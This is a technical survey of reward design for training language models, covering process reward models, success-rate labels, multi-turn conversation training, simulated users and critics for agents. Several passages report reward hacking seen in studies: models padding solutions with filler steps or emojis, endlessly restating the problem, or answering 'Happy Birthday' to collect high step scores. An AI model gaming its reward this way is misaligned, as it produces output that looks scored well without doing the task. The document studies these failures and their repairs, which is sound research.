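Correctness labels usually come from people. For PRM800K, the best-known dataset of this kind, Lightman and colleagues had annotators mark each step as good, neutral or bad. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a similar procedure in which annotators look for the first significant error. A step counts as a significant error if its reasoning is wrong, or if it makes the right answer unreachable unless the writer revises it. To apply the second condition, annotators have to judge whether later steps could still reach the right answer, so even human correctness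 labels can involve a little forecasting.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with sampling. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimates this from eight completions. The "soft" label is the success rate, which estimates the action value (Q) of the step for the model that writes the completions. The "hard" label is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 if all fail. The wrong discount in the example gets a hard label of 1 because two completions corrected the mistake. The hard label is therefore also a kind of value estimate, for a solver that gets eight attempts.

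*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) scores each step by the change in the success rate instead. The rate before a step is the state value V and the rate after it is Q, so the change is the step's advantage. This advantage can be positive, unlike A*, because the model that completes the solution is not a perfect solver.

### Why success rates are poor at finding wrong steps

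*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares models trained on different labels. It argues that a process reward model should assess whether the current step is correct, while a value model predicts whether the solution will succeed. Training on sampled success rates mixes the two tasks.

They tested the models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The benchmark combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions into one score out of 100. The table gives the average over four sets of problems, then the scores for the easiest set (GSM8K) and the hardest (Omni-MATH). The last column shows how often the model picked a correct answer from eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks.

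| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench average | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 64.3% |
| Success rates, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| AI judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison because both models learned from the same solutions. Success rates gave better results on school mathematics and much worse ones on olympiad problems. Zhang and colleagues attribute the worse results to the model that writes the completions, which can recover from a wrong step or fail after a correct one. On a very hard problem it may fail nearly every time, so even a good step gets a low score.

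The order is different for choosing among finished solutions. Of the reward models, the one trained on Qwen success-rate labels did best and the one trained on human labels did slightly worse. The gaps are small, though, and a majority vote over the eight answers did better than any of the models, at 66.2%. This order makes sense if the model trained on success rates has learned to predict outcomes, because such a model would probably not penalise a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, a model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data found the error only 3.8% of the time, while one trained on human labels found it 38.2%.

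The kind of label also determines how to combine the step scores into one score for the whole solution. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying them or taking the lowest is reasonable. A success rate already takes account of everything written so far, so the last one is enough. For example, a correct solution to the coat problem might have success rates of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1. The lowest score, 0.5, only shows that the problem looked difficult at the start. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked better for models trained on success rates, and the lowest score or the product worked better for the others.

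To improve the labels, they kept only the solutions for which sampling and the AI judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a model trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger dataset filtered in the same way, scored 73.5.

These results are evidence against using success rates to find mistakes. Setlur and colleagues instead want to train a model to reach correct answers. They point out that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to a solution. For their goal, a step's correctness matters less than its effect on the chance of success.

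### What happens when training adds up step scores

A sum of success rates counts the chance of success again at every step. The wrong solution to the coat problem has a total of 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.5. A correct solution that skips the restatement might score 0.75, 1 and 1, for a total of 2.75. Each extra restatement adds 0.5, so three more would raise the wrong solution's total to 3.0, above the correct solution's. The changes in success rate, by contrast, add up to −0.5 for the wrong solution and 0.5 for the correct one, however often the model restates the problem.

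*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of padding in practice. Gao, Xu and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for each step. The step scores came from a process reward model trained on hard labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*.

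The language model learned to write large numbers of short, useless steps, some just a single word or an emoji. In one example, sensible steps such as "Establish formula" scored above 0.9, and filler such as "Step ready" still scored 0.12. The example's total return was 146.42, although a correct final answer was worth only 5. The next table shows the model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark when it always chose the most probable token.

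| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.90% |
| Correct final answer only | 30.58% |
| Final answer and step scores | 11.16% |
| Final answer and clipped step scores | 30.30% |
| Final answer and differences between step scores | 30.68% |
| Final answer and both repairs | 31.44% |

The 11.16% figure comes from the first of five passes through the data, because accuracy fell further afterwards. This result is direct evidence that treating a value as a reward can damage a language model. The scores estimated future success, but training added them up as if each were a separate reward for its step, and the model ended up less accurate than before training.

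Rewarding every step can also improve training. When Wang and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, its score rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With a learned outcome score as the only reward, the model reached 81.8% and 31.3%. They limited text to 512 tokens, which may have left too little room for padding to increase the reward.

Summing step scores can also cause trouble when the scores are not values. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained their process reward model on PRM800K, so its scores estimated correctness. When they used the sum of these scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. Reasoning steps that planned an approach had high scores, while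 mistaken steps in the solution had negative ones, so the model learned to plan and then stop without solving the problem.

### Using differences between scores

Gao and colleagues call one of their repairs Delta. It replaces the reward for each step with

step reward = score of this step − score of the next step

The last step gets no step reward because the final answer already has its own reward, and the step before it keeps its full score. For the wrong solution to the coat problem, the step rewards are −0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Excluding the reward for the final answer, the returns from each step onward are therefore 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Except at the last step, each return equals the step's own score, so adding later steps does not increase it.

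Delta subtracts scores in the opposite order from a measure of progress, which is the current step's score minus the previous step's. But PPO also subtracts its critic's prediction of the return. If the critic is accurate, this leaves the step's score minus the average score expected at that point, which is roughly the step's progress.

Their other repair, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and changes any positive result to 0. Most ordinary steps then score 0, and poor ones get negative scores. Like A*, a clipped score is never positive, so padding a solution with extra steps cannot raise its total.

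The repairs mostly prevent harm. Across six Qwen models, adding the repaired step scores to the final-answer reward changed MATH accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points.

Setlur and colleagues report larger gains from rewarding progress directly. They combine two quantities to decide how strongly to reinforce each step:

weight of a step = learner's chance of success after it + α × change in another model's chance of success

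They call the other model the *prover*, and α sets how much its progress counts. Using the learner as its own prover would add nothing, because training on final answers already estimates the learner's own advantages. A very weak prover fails and a very strong one succeeds regardless of the step, so neither can distinguish good steps from bad.

The prover can be the learner itself, given several attempts to finish the solution. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)⁴. A step that raises q from 5% to 15% raises this chance from 19% to 48%, which makes the progress easier to detect. But a step that raises q from 50% to 75% raises this chance only from 94% to 99.6%.

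Setlur and colleagues used separate Gemma models as provers for reinforcement learning. The trained models were over 7% more accurate on test problems than models trained with a learned outcome score alone, and needed between a sixth and a fifth as much data. A 2-billion-parameter prover worked best, even for training a 9-billion-parameter model.

In another experiment, the prover's success rate replaced its progress as the step score. The learner then began every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and got stuck doing so, although correct answers would have earned more. A strong prover can solve most problems after a restatement, so the restatement scored highly. It made no progress, however, because the prover could solve the problem just as well before it.

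This failure has a slightly different cause from the padding that Gao and colleagues saw. In the method of Setlur and colleagues, the prover's scores for later steps do not add to the weight of an earlier one. In theory, Q and the advantage give the same update if training considers every possible next step, because they differ only by V, which is the same for all of those steps. In practice, training samples only a few steps, and a large positive weight makes any step it samples more likely. Subtracting V removes that positive weight from steps that make no progress.

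### Using the lowest score

Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with a minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and every later step gets 0. Adding good steps cannot raise the lowest score, so a model gains nothing by padding its solution. The minimum suits their scores because they estimate correctness. If the scores were success rates, it would penalise correct solutions to problems that looked difficult at the start.

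Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3 on the five benchmarks when trained with the minimum and no access to correct answers. When trained on checked final answers, it averaged 48.3 and took about three times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks. Combining step scores with checked answers for a tenth of the problems gave an average of 53.3. Most of the combination's lead over checked answers alone comes from one small test, AMC 2023, where it scored 82.5 compared with 60.0. On the other four tests, it averaged 46.0 compared with 45.3.

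Using the minimum only delayed exploitation of the step scores. At around step 270, the model trained only on step scores began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it gave these phrases high scores without any information about whether a solution would follow. An accurate success rate would have fallen to 0 when the response ended without an answer. Correctness scores therefore have their own weakness as rewards, because a sentence with no mistakes can score highly without contributing to a solution.

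### Making value differences more accurate

Taking differences removes the repeated counting, but it does not correct bad estimates. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the quality of the estimates matters. Its critic estimates the value of an unfinished solution using up to 31 other attempts at the same problem, each marked right or wrong. These attempts provide information about which answers are correct and how the language model tends to continue.

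The critic must not receive the outcome of the attempt it is scoring. If it did, it could predict that outcome from the first token onward, every difference between consecutive predictions would be 0, and the language model would learn nothing. In a test, a critic with this information reached zero training loss, but its predictions did not correlate with useful token values.

To measure the critic's accuracy, Manvi and colleagues generated eight completions from each of several points in partial solutions and compared the success rates with the critic's predictions. In the middle third of a solution, the error was 0.12 with the other attempts and 0.29 without them. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with PPO, where a setting called λ controls how much training relies on the critic. At λ = 0.99, a token's advantage depends mostly on the final outcome, while at λ = 0 it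 is the change in the critic's estimate from one token to the next.

| Training method | AIME 2025 | MATH 500 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.48% | 72.35% |
| GRPO | 18.96% | 79.60% |
| PPO with ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.29% | 78.90% |
| PPO with in-context critic, λ = 0.99 | 16.56% | 79.75% |
| PPO with ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.46% | 71.50% |
| PPO with in-context critic, λ = 0 | 29.27% | 84.65% |

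The same advantage formula gave the best results with an accurate critic and nearly the worst with an ordinary one. The accurate critic had also learned from a large collection of earlier attempts that GRPO did not use, but this can't explain its whole gain over GRPO, because the ordinary critic had learned from the same attempts.

The experiment used one small model, mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, and 1,024 new attempts. Manvi and colleagues kept the critic fixed during training, so we don't yet know whether it stays accurate over a long run in which the language model keeps changing. Reading so many attempts also takes a lot of memory.

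Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, avoid training a critic or a process reward model. Their method, SPRO, uses the language model's own log-ratios. At each token it adds up β × log-ratio over the text so far, and the intermediate values cancel as they do for DPO:

running total = rewards so far + V(text so far) − V(prompt)

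Apart from the constant V(prompt), this running total is the bootstrapped return that Marklund and Van Roy use to model human choices. SPRO subtracts the average running total at the same token position across the sampled responses that reach it, which removes the constant. It then adds the result to GRPO's advantage for the final answer. If only one response is long enough to reach a position, the added term is 0 there, so it doesn't reward the extra length.

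Wu and colleagues report that SPRO reached 12.9% higher test accuracy than GRPO, and matched GRPO's accuracy with 29% of the GPU time. They argue that the language model should provide better step rewards than a separate network, because training is already moving it towards the best policy. But any language model's log-ratios are correct advantages for some reward function, which may not be the one for this task. Using them as step rewards could also reinforce whatever changes training has already made, good or bad. In SPRO, the reward for the final answer ties training to correctness. The results are somewhat reassuring on this point, since the model's responses became shorter while its choices stayed varied.

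### What developers use

Published training recipes mostly rely on final outcomes. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. In 2025, Wu and colleagues wrote that most reinforcement learning algorithms for reasoning used only outcome rewards. In 2026, Manvi and colleagues still described GRPO, which usually scores only the finished response, as the current standard. The recipes for DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 described earlier also use rules, outcome reward models and generative judges. Companies that don't publish their methods may train differently.

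Recent papers give reasons for this caution. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that learned step scores are risky as the main reward because a language model can exploit their systematic errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that process reward models bring back the weakness that developers had removed by checking final answers with a program. It proposes checking individual steps with programs too. These checks need no step labels, but they can only test what a program can express.

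Researchers still use learned step scores where no program can check the steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a model to score each step of a task that combines reasoning with document retrieval, based on whether the logic is valid and whether the retrieved passages support it. These scores guide a search for better and worse solutions to use as preference pairs.

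## Training for whole conversations

In mathematics, a program can finish a solution many times from a given step and check the answers, which gives a good estimate of that step's value. This is harder in a conversation because what happens next depends on the user, so most developers avoid the problem by training on one response at a time. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, in which developers take a recorded conversation, treat everything before the last response as a long prompt, and train the model only on that response. According to *MUSIC* (2025), most pairs in widely used preference datasets also either have a single turn or differ only in the final one. The practice continues in the *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a reward model for spoken dialogue that compares the model's next response with a reference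 response to the same dialogue.

This method also suits whole conversations if the score is Q* or the optimal advantage, but it ignores effects on later turns if the score is an immediate reward. Even the right kind of score may not be enough, because the recorded histories usually contain another model's responses, while the trained model has to respond well in its own conversations. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch *covariate shift* and argue that it makes models perform worse as conversations get longer.

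### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

One remedy is to keep the training method and change what the label measures. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that chatbots rarely ask for clarification because annotators don't see how the conversation continues, and so may prefer a complete answer that guesses the user's meaning. This is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, which Knox had helped propose a year earlier, that annotators already choose by regret.

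The experiments used short factual questions, many of which have different correct answers under different interpretations. A model proposes several clarifying questions and puts each one to a group of simulated users, one for each correct answer. Each user replies with their answer in mind, and a model then gives a final answer. A clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they had in mind. A direct answer is scored the same way, without the extra turn, and wins ties so that the model does not ask needlessly.

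Suppose a question has two interpretations, each intended by one of two users. A direct answer satisfies at most one user, so it scores at most 0.5. A clarifying question scores 1 if the model then answers both users correctly. If the model answers only one correctly, the clarifying question scores 0.5, and a direct answer with the same score is preferred. The label is therefore based on the action value (Q) for the model that gives the final answer, not the optimal action value (Q*), because that model's mistakes affect the score.

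Zhang and colleagues tested the labels by using DPO to train models on the same pairs of clarifying questions, ranked in different ways. For the single-turn baseline, they ranked the questions with Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single responses. The table gives F1, a measure of overlap between each model's answers and the correct ones, on 1,960 test questions.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
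|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, questions ranked by Starling | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, questions ranked by later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking by later answers added 5 to 7 F1 points for every model, while Starling's ranking clearly helped only Llama 2. Some of the gain may come from the simulation, since F1 also rose on unambiguous questions, which have nothing to clarify (from 31.0 to 38.3 for Llama 2). The simulated users knew the correct answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but other replies may have hinted at it.

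They also trained a model to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering. A separate network trained to make this choice was better at recognising ambiguous questions (59.0% against 53.7%), but following its decisions gave a slightly lower F1 (23.9 against 24.3). Asking about an ambiguous question helps only if the model can use the reply. The study allowed only one clarifying question, so it did not test whether a model stops asking at the right point.

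### Simulating the turns that follow

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, apply the same idea to longer tasks. Their method continues the conversation several times from each candidate response, with GPT-4o-mini playing a user who has a goal. It then computes

score of response = average over continuations of (task success − length penalty + interactivity)

An AI judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1. To save computation, the simulation stops after a fixed number of turns.

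The result is an estimate of Q for the model and the simulated user, cut off at the last simulated turn, though Wu and colleagues call it a "multiturn-aware reward". The formula also counts what happened before the response, but that part is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when they are compared.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One response writes the code immediately, assuming the user wants punctuation and common words removed. Another asks what the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the code, but simulating two or three more turns gives the question a much higher score, because it leads to a correct program.

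The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on these scores and tested it with simulated users on writing documents, coding and mathematics.

| Model | Similarity to target document (BLEU) | Code passing tests | Correct mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Starting model prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM with PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
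| CollabLLM with online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Neither baseline had any further training, so the table does not show that looking ahead caused the gains. Wu and colleagues tested this more directly on the document task by training models on immediate helpfulness, on immediate task success, and on the full formula with no simulated turns. All three did worse than models trained with simulated turns.

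Then 201 people each wrote a document with one of the assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the starting model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given. On a separate question-answering benchmark, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the starting model. But it answered 72.3% of unambiguous questions directly, down from 90.4%.

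A follow-up, *CollabSciReM* (2026), keeps the training method and changes only the reward, to suit scientific conversations. On a benchmark of multi-turn science questions, a Llama model scored 6.83 before training, 7.02 after training with the CollabLLM-style reward, and 7.15 after training with the new reward. Most of the small overall gain came from the CollabLLM-style reward.

### Comparing finished conversations

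Another remedy is to collect labels only for finished conversations and have the optimiser assign credit to individual responses. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* argues that a rater can hardly judge a clarifying question without seeing how the user replies and what the chatbot does next. Similarly, a seller's high opening price may look like a mistake on its own but be part of a good negotiating strategy.

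Its method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), trains a preference model to predict which of two complete conversations is better. During training, the language model produces two conversations from the same starting point, and the preference model compares them. MTPO defines a new kind of action value for each response:

Q = chance that the finished conversation beats one by a rival policy − later KL penalties

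The rival starts from the beginning of the conversation, so a response gets no credit for being the best option in a bad situation that the model created. In MTPO the rival is the model itself. Training aims to find a *Nash equilibrium*, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time after accounting for KL penalties. A critic estimates the value of the conversation at each turn, and the language model learns from the resulting advantages. Unlike the critic, the preference model supplies a reward, because nothing follows a finished conversation.

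The researchers also built a multi-turn version of RLHF, with a Bradley-Terry reward model for finished conversations. They tested both methods on a simulated teacher who has to find out how a student likes to learn. The comparison is especially useful because it includes two ways of labelling single responses:

- A judge compared two responses by their likely effect on the whole conversation. These labels are forecasts.
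- The researchers continued both conversations to the end and compared the results. These labels estimate Q for the model that continued them.

An AI judge preferred multi-turn RLHF to ordinary single-response RLHF with forecast labels 60.1% of the time, and to the same method with Q labels 59.2% of the time. It preferred a variant of MTPO to these two baselines 64.6% and 63.4% of the time, respectively. The two single-response methods were about equally good.

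Q labels should have made training on single responses work well, but they describe the model as it was when they were made. The researchers suggest that the labels become biased as the model changes, which is the same limit a frozen reward model has.

The full results are more mixed than these figures. Ordinary RLHF with forecast labels beat the model from before reinforcement learning 83.6% of the time, while multi-turn RLHF beat it only 78.8% of the time. The models also had at most 3 billion parameters, and AI systems played the student and supplied all the preferences.

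### Predicting the difference in future return

Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, needs no critic. It picks a turn in a conversation that the current model has had with a simulated user. The model writes two responses at that point and continues each conversation to the end. An existing reward model scores both finished conversations, and training reduces the squared gap between the two sides of

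(1/η) × (log-ratio of first response − log-ratio of second) ≈ score of first conversation − score of second

The log-ratios compare the new model with the model from the previous round, and 1/η has the same role as β. Each conversation's score is a noisy estimate of Q for its response. A lucky reply from the user can distort one pair, but minimising squared error fits the average, so these distortions cancel over many pairs. This avoids the problem that unpredictable users cause for DPO.

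The reward model in REFUEL gives a reward for the finished conversation. The log-ratio that the language model learns equals Q minus a constant for each prompt, so it is a regularised advantage.

In the ambiguous-question example, one exact round of REFUEL with 1/η at 0.2 has the same effect as training on the reference model's own Q. The model then starts by asking for clarification 82% of the time. The round also makes the model less likely to ask again after the user has clarified, so asking at the start now has a value of 0.86. A second round uses this new value and raises the 82% to 96%. Fresh conversations in each round keep the estimates up to date.

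Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B simulating the user. They also trained models with almost the same loss but without one or both of REFUEL's changes. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's conversations to the starting model's.

| Who wrote the earlier responses | What training optimises | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
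| Models in the dataset | Last response | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Current model | Last response | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Models in the dataset | Rest of the conversation | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Current model (REFUEL) | Rest of the conversation | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

The usual method did best on the first turn and worst on the fifth. Most of its shortfall by the fifth turn disappeared when the model trained on its own conversation histories, even though training still optimised only the last response. Part of what looks like short-sightedness may therefore come from a lack of training on the model's own conversations. The test used 500 prompts, so gaps of two or three points at a single turn could be due to chance.

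In a second experiment, the user's questions came from a dataset and did not depend on the model's responses. REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons with the starting model, and the usual single-response training won 70.4%. A method that optimised the rest of the conversation from recorded histories won only 34.4%, so optimising for later turns can do much worse than optimising for single responses if the histories are wrong.

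Training a model on its own conversation histories doesn't correct faulty scores from the reward model either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model trained for clinical counselling continued its own conversations with a simulated user, and its reward was the average score of its replies. It exploited the reward model in much the same ways as in single-response training, for example by asking several questions at once.

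Averaging also gives different results for different kinds of score. In the running example, guessing has an average immediate reward of 0.5, while asking once and then answering has an average of (−0.1 + 1.0)/2 = 0.45, so the model would guess. With Q* scores, the averages are 0.5 and 0.95, and asking a second question lowers the average to 0.93, so the model would ask exactly once. Averaging avoids the endless questions that come from summing Q*, but with true rewards it can favor the worse conversation when conversations vary in length.

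### When the user is simulated

All of these methods estimate values with simulated users, so the values are correct only for people who behave like the simulation. *AutoSim* (2026) found that a language model playing a search user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Changing the prompt did not make the simulated sessions hard to tell from real ones, but changing the model's weights helped. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 22 language models and two specially trained simulators on coding and writing tasks and also found a large gap between simulated and real users.

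Simulated users are usually too helpful. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, who volunteered information and never became truly frustrated. Their helpfulness can change which response looks best. In the running example, the clarifying question beats a guess if users always reply, as simulated users might, but not if half of them leave.

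In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters to people. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on whole conversations, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on what real people had written to chatbots. Then 283 people used two assistants side by side for at least five turns of a writing task.

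People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing simulator 57.3% of the time. In automatic tests, a larger simulator produced a better assistant only when the simulator was fine-tuned.

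CollabLLM also trained its model with a role-playing simulator, but people preferred the trained model to the starting one. The two studies used similar writing tasks but different models, simulators and rewards, so it is unclear why the results differ. Suh and colleagues do show that training can raise the reward with a simulated user without helping real people at all.

Real conversations avoid this problem but cost more. Wu and colleagues paid participants $10 per conversation, and the conversations took 28.4 minutes on average. At that rate, one conversation for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 reward-model prompts would cost $330,000, and each comparison needs two conversations. *MUSIC* calls human annotation of this kind of data prohibitively expensive and instead trains reward models on artificial pairs that differ over several turns. This brought the models' judgements of conversations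 closer to those of advanced AI judges without making them worse on single-turn benchmarks.

### Where single-response training holds its own

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant on single responses, using histories from real conversations and the same AI judges. On WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, this assistant beat the three trained with role-playing simulators in 57–63% of comparisons. It tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3%. Realistic histories apparently helped more than simulating later turns with an unrealistic user.

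The single-response assistant has an advantage on WildBench, because the benchmark supplies a history and scores only the next response, as in that assistant's training. An early question that improves a later answer earns no credit. When the assistants had whole conversations with a new simulator fine-tuned on other real data, the single-response assistant scored 80.9 out of 100. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.8, and the best of those trained with role-playing simulators scored 76.8.

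Single-response training has also done well on reasoning problems. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model either to answer once or to try again after simple feedback. Both versions were about equally accurate when allowed eight turns, but the version trained on several turns was worse when allowed only one. For the model trained on single answers, eight independent attempts worked about as well as eight turns. Seeing its earlier wrong answers had helped it little, so leaving future value out of single-response training excluded almost nothing.

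Training on single responses falls short most clearly in tasks where an early response determines what the model finds out, such as answering ambiguous questions, helping to write documents that the user has only half planned, and teaching students who learn in different ways. Even for these tasks, the evidence comes mostly from simulated users. The human studies in CollabLLM and in Suh and colleagues' paper compared assistants trained on multi-turn conversations with untrained models or with other multi-turn-trained assistants, but not with assistants trained on single responses.

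## Training agents on long tasks

An agent that repairs software or changes a customer's booking may take dozens or hundreds of actions, such as opening files, running commands and searching databases. Often the only clear feedback comes at the end, for example when software tests pass or fail. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of these agents, observes that a single final reward becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer.

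The environment also responds in ways the agent can't fully predict. In mathematics, researchers can restart a solution from any step and sample more completions to estimate that step's value. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents often can't return to an earlier step, because they may have sent an email or deleted a file.

A score for each action would give earlier feedback, but the developer has to know whether the score is a reward, an action value or an advantage. Suppose a coding agent has a 40% chance of fixing a bug, and opening the right file raises this to 70%. If only a working fix earns a reward, opening the file has a reward of 0, an action value of 0.7 and an advantage of 0.3. Opening it again has the same reward and action value but an advantage of 0. A developer who added up action values as if they were rewards would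 give the agent another 0.7 every time it reopened the file.

The main designs of 2025 and 2026 estimate different quantities and use them differently.

| Design | Learned quantity | Data | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group comparison | None; the group's average outcome stands in for a state value | Final outcomes of several attempts at one task | Gives every action in an attempt the same advantage |
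| Learned critic | State value for the current agent | Returns from the agent's own attempts | Turns returns into a separate advantage for each action |
| Turn-level advantage model | Advantage of each turn | Pairs of attempts at one task, ranked by outcome | Ranks possible next turns |
| Agent process reward model | Action value for the latest version of the agent | Average outcomes after each recorded action | Serves as the score in one-step training with a KL penalty |
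| Overseer approval (MONA) | Forecast of an action's usefulness | An overseer's judgement, made without seeing the outcome | Adds to the immediate reward, with no look-ahead |

### Comparing whole attempts

GRPO needs only final outcomes. If one of four attempts succeeds, the average outcome is 0.25, and every action in the successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 before any rescaling, including pointless searches and mistaken edits that the agent later reversed. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) criticises GRPO for failing to separate critical actions from irrelevant ones. Irrelevant actions also occur in failed attempts, so their effect averages out over enough data, but collecting long attempts takes a lot of compute.

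*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) gets more information from the same attempts. Its method, GiGPO, looks for states that several attempts passed through and compares what the agent did next. In a shopping task, for example, several attempts reached the same page of search results. GiGPO ranked opening the first item above opening the second, and both above moving to the next page. *State2State* (2026) gives the formula, in which ω sets the weight of the local comparison:

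advantage of an action = advantage of the whole attempt + ω × advantage among actions from the same state

Averaging the returns of attempts that pass through the same state estimates that state's value without a critic. This works well in an online shop with a limited number of pages, but two long coding sessions may never pass through the same state.

### When a critic is worth its cost

A critic can give each action its own advantage, even in a state the agent has reached only once, but the critic's errors also affect training. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

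They measure how closely an estimated update points in the same direction as the ideal one, using the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the same direction. For a batch of B attempts, the expected cosine is about

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here c is the cosine for the method's average update, and ν measures how noisy individual updates are. A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but cannot raise the cosine above c.

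As a hypothetical example, suppose PPO's critic gives c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 attempts, the cosine is about 0.57 for PPO and 0.30 for GRPO. With 10,000 attempts, it is about 0.80 for PPO and 0.95 for GRPO. GRPO overtakes PPO at 1,500 attempts. In a simulated running task, Wei and colleagues found that GRPO's ν rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions, so GRPO needed larger batches on longer tasks.

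They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to work in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns. Hidden tests checked the final state of the machine. With batches of 128 or 512 attempts, PPO scored up to 5.9 percentage points higher than GRPO. PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With batches of 2,048, the methods scored within 0.6 points of each other, and GRPO reached the same performance as PPO with 18–29% less computation.

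The terminal experiment had only one training run per setting. Its critics had access to the grading tests and the target state, which the agent did not, so a critic with less information might help less.

Other recent designs change what the critic evaluates. For games lasting more than 100 turns, *Odysseus* (2026) uses a small network that outputs one value per turn. *VETTA* (2026) uses one critic that outputs both a value for the conversation before each response and a value at each token in that response.

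Critics are hard to compare across training methods because each one evaluates a different agent's attempts. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that its critic explained more of the variation in outcomes than PPO's did, although both were trained on the same kind of target. The difference may have arisen only because the new method produced outcomes that were easier to predict.

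### Learning the advantage of a turn

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to estimate advantages directly, without estimating values first. In the paper's main task, an agent writes a Python function with a simulated collaborator. The agent starts with an incomplete description and has up to ten rounds to ask questions and submit its code. The reward is 1 if the function passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

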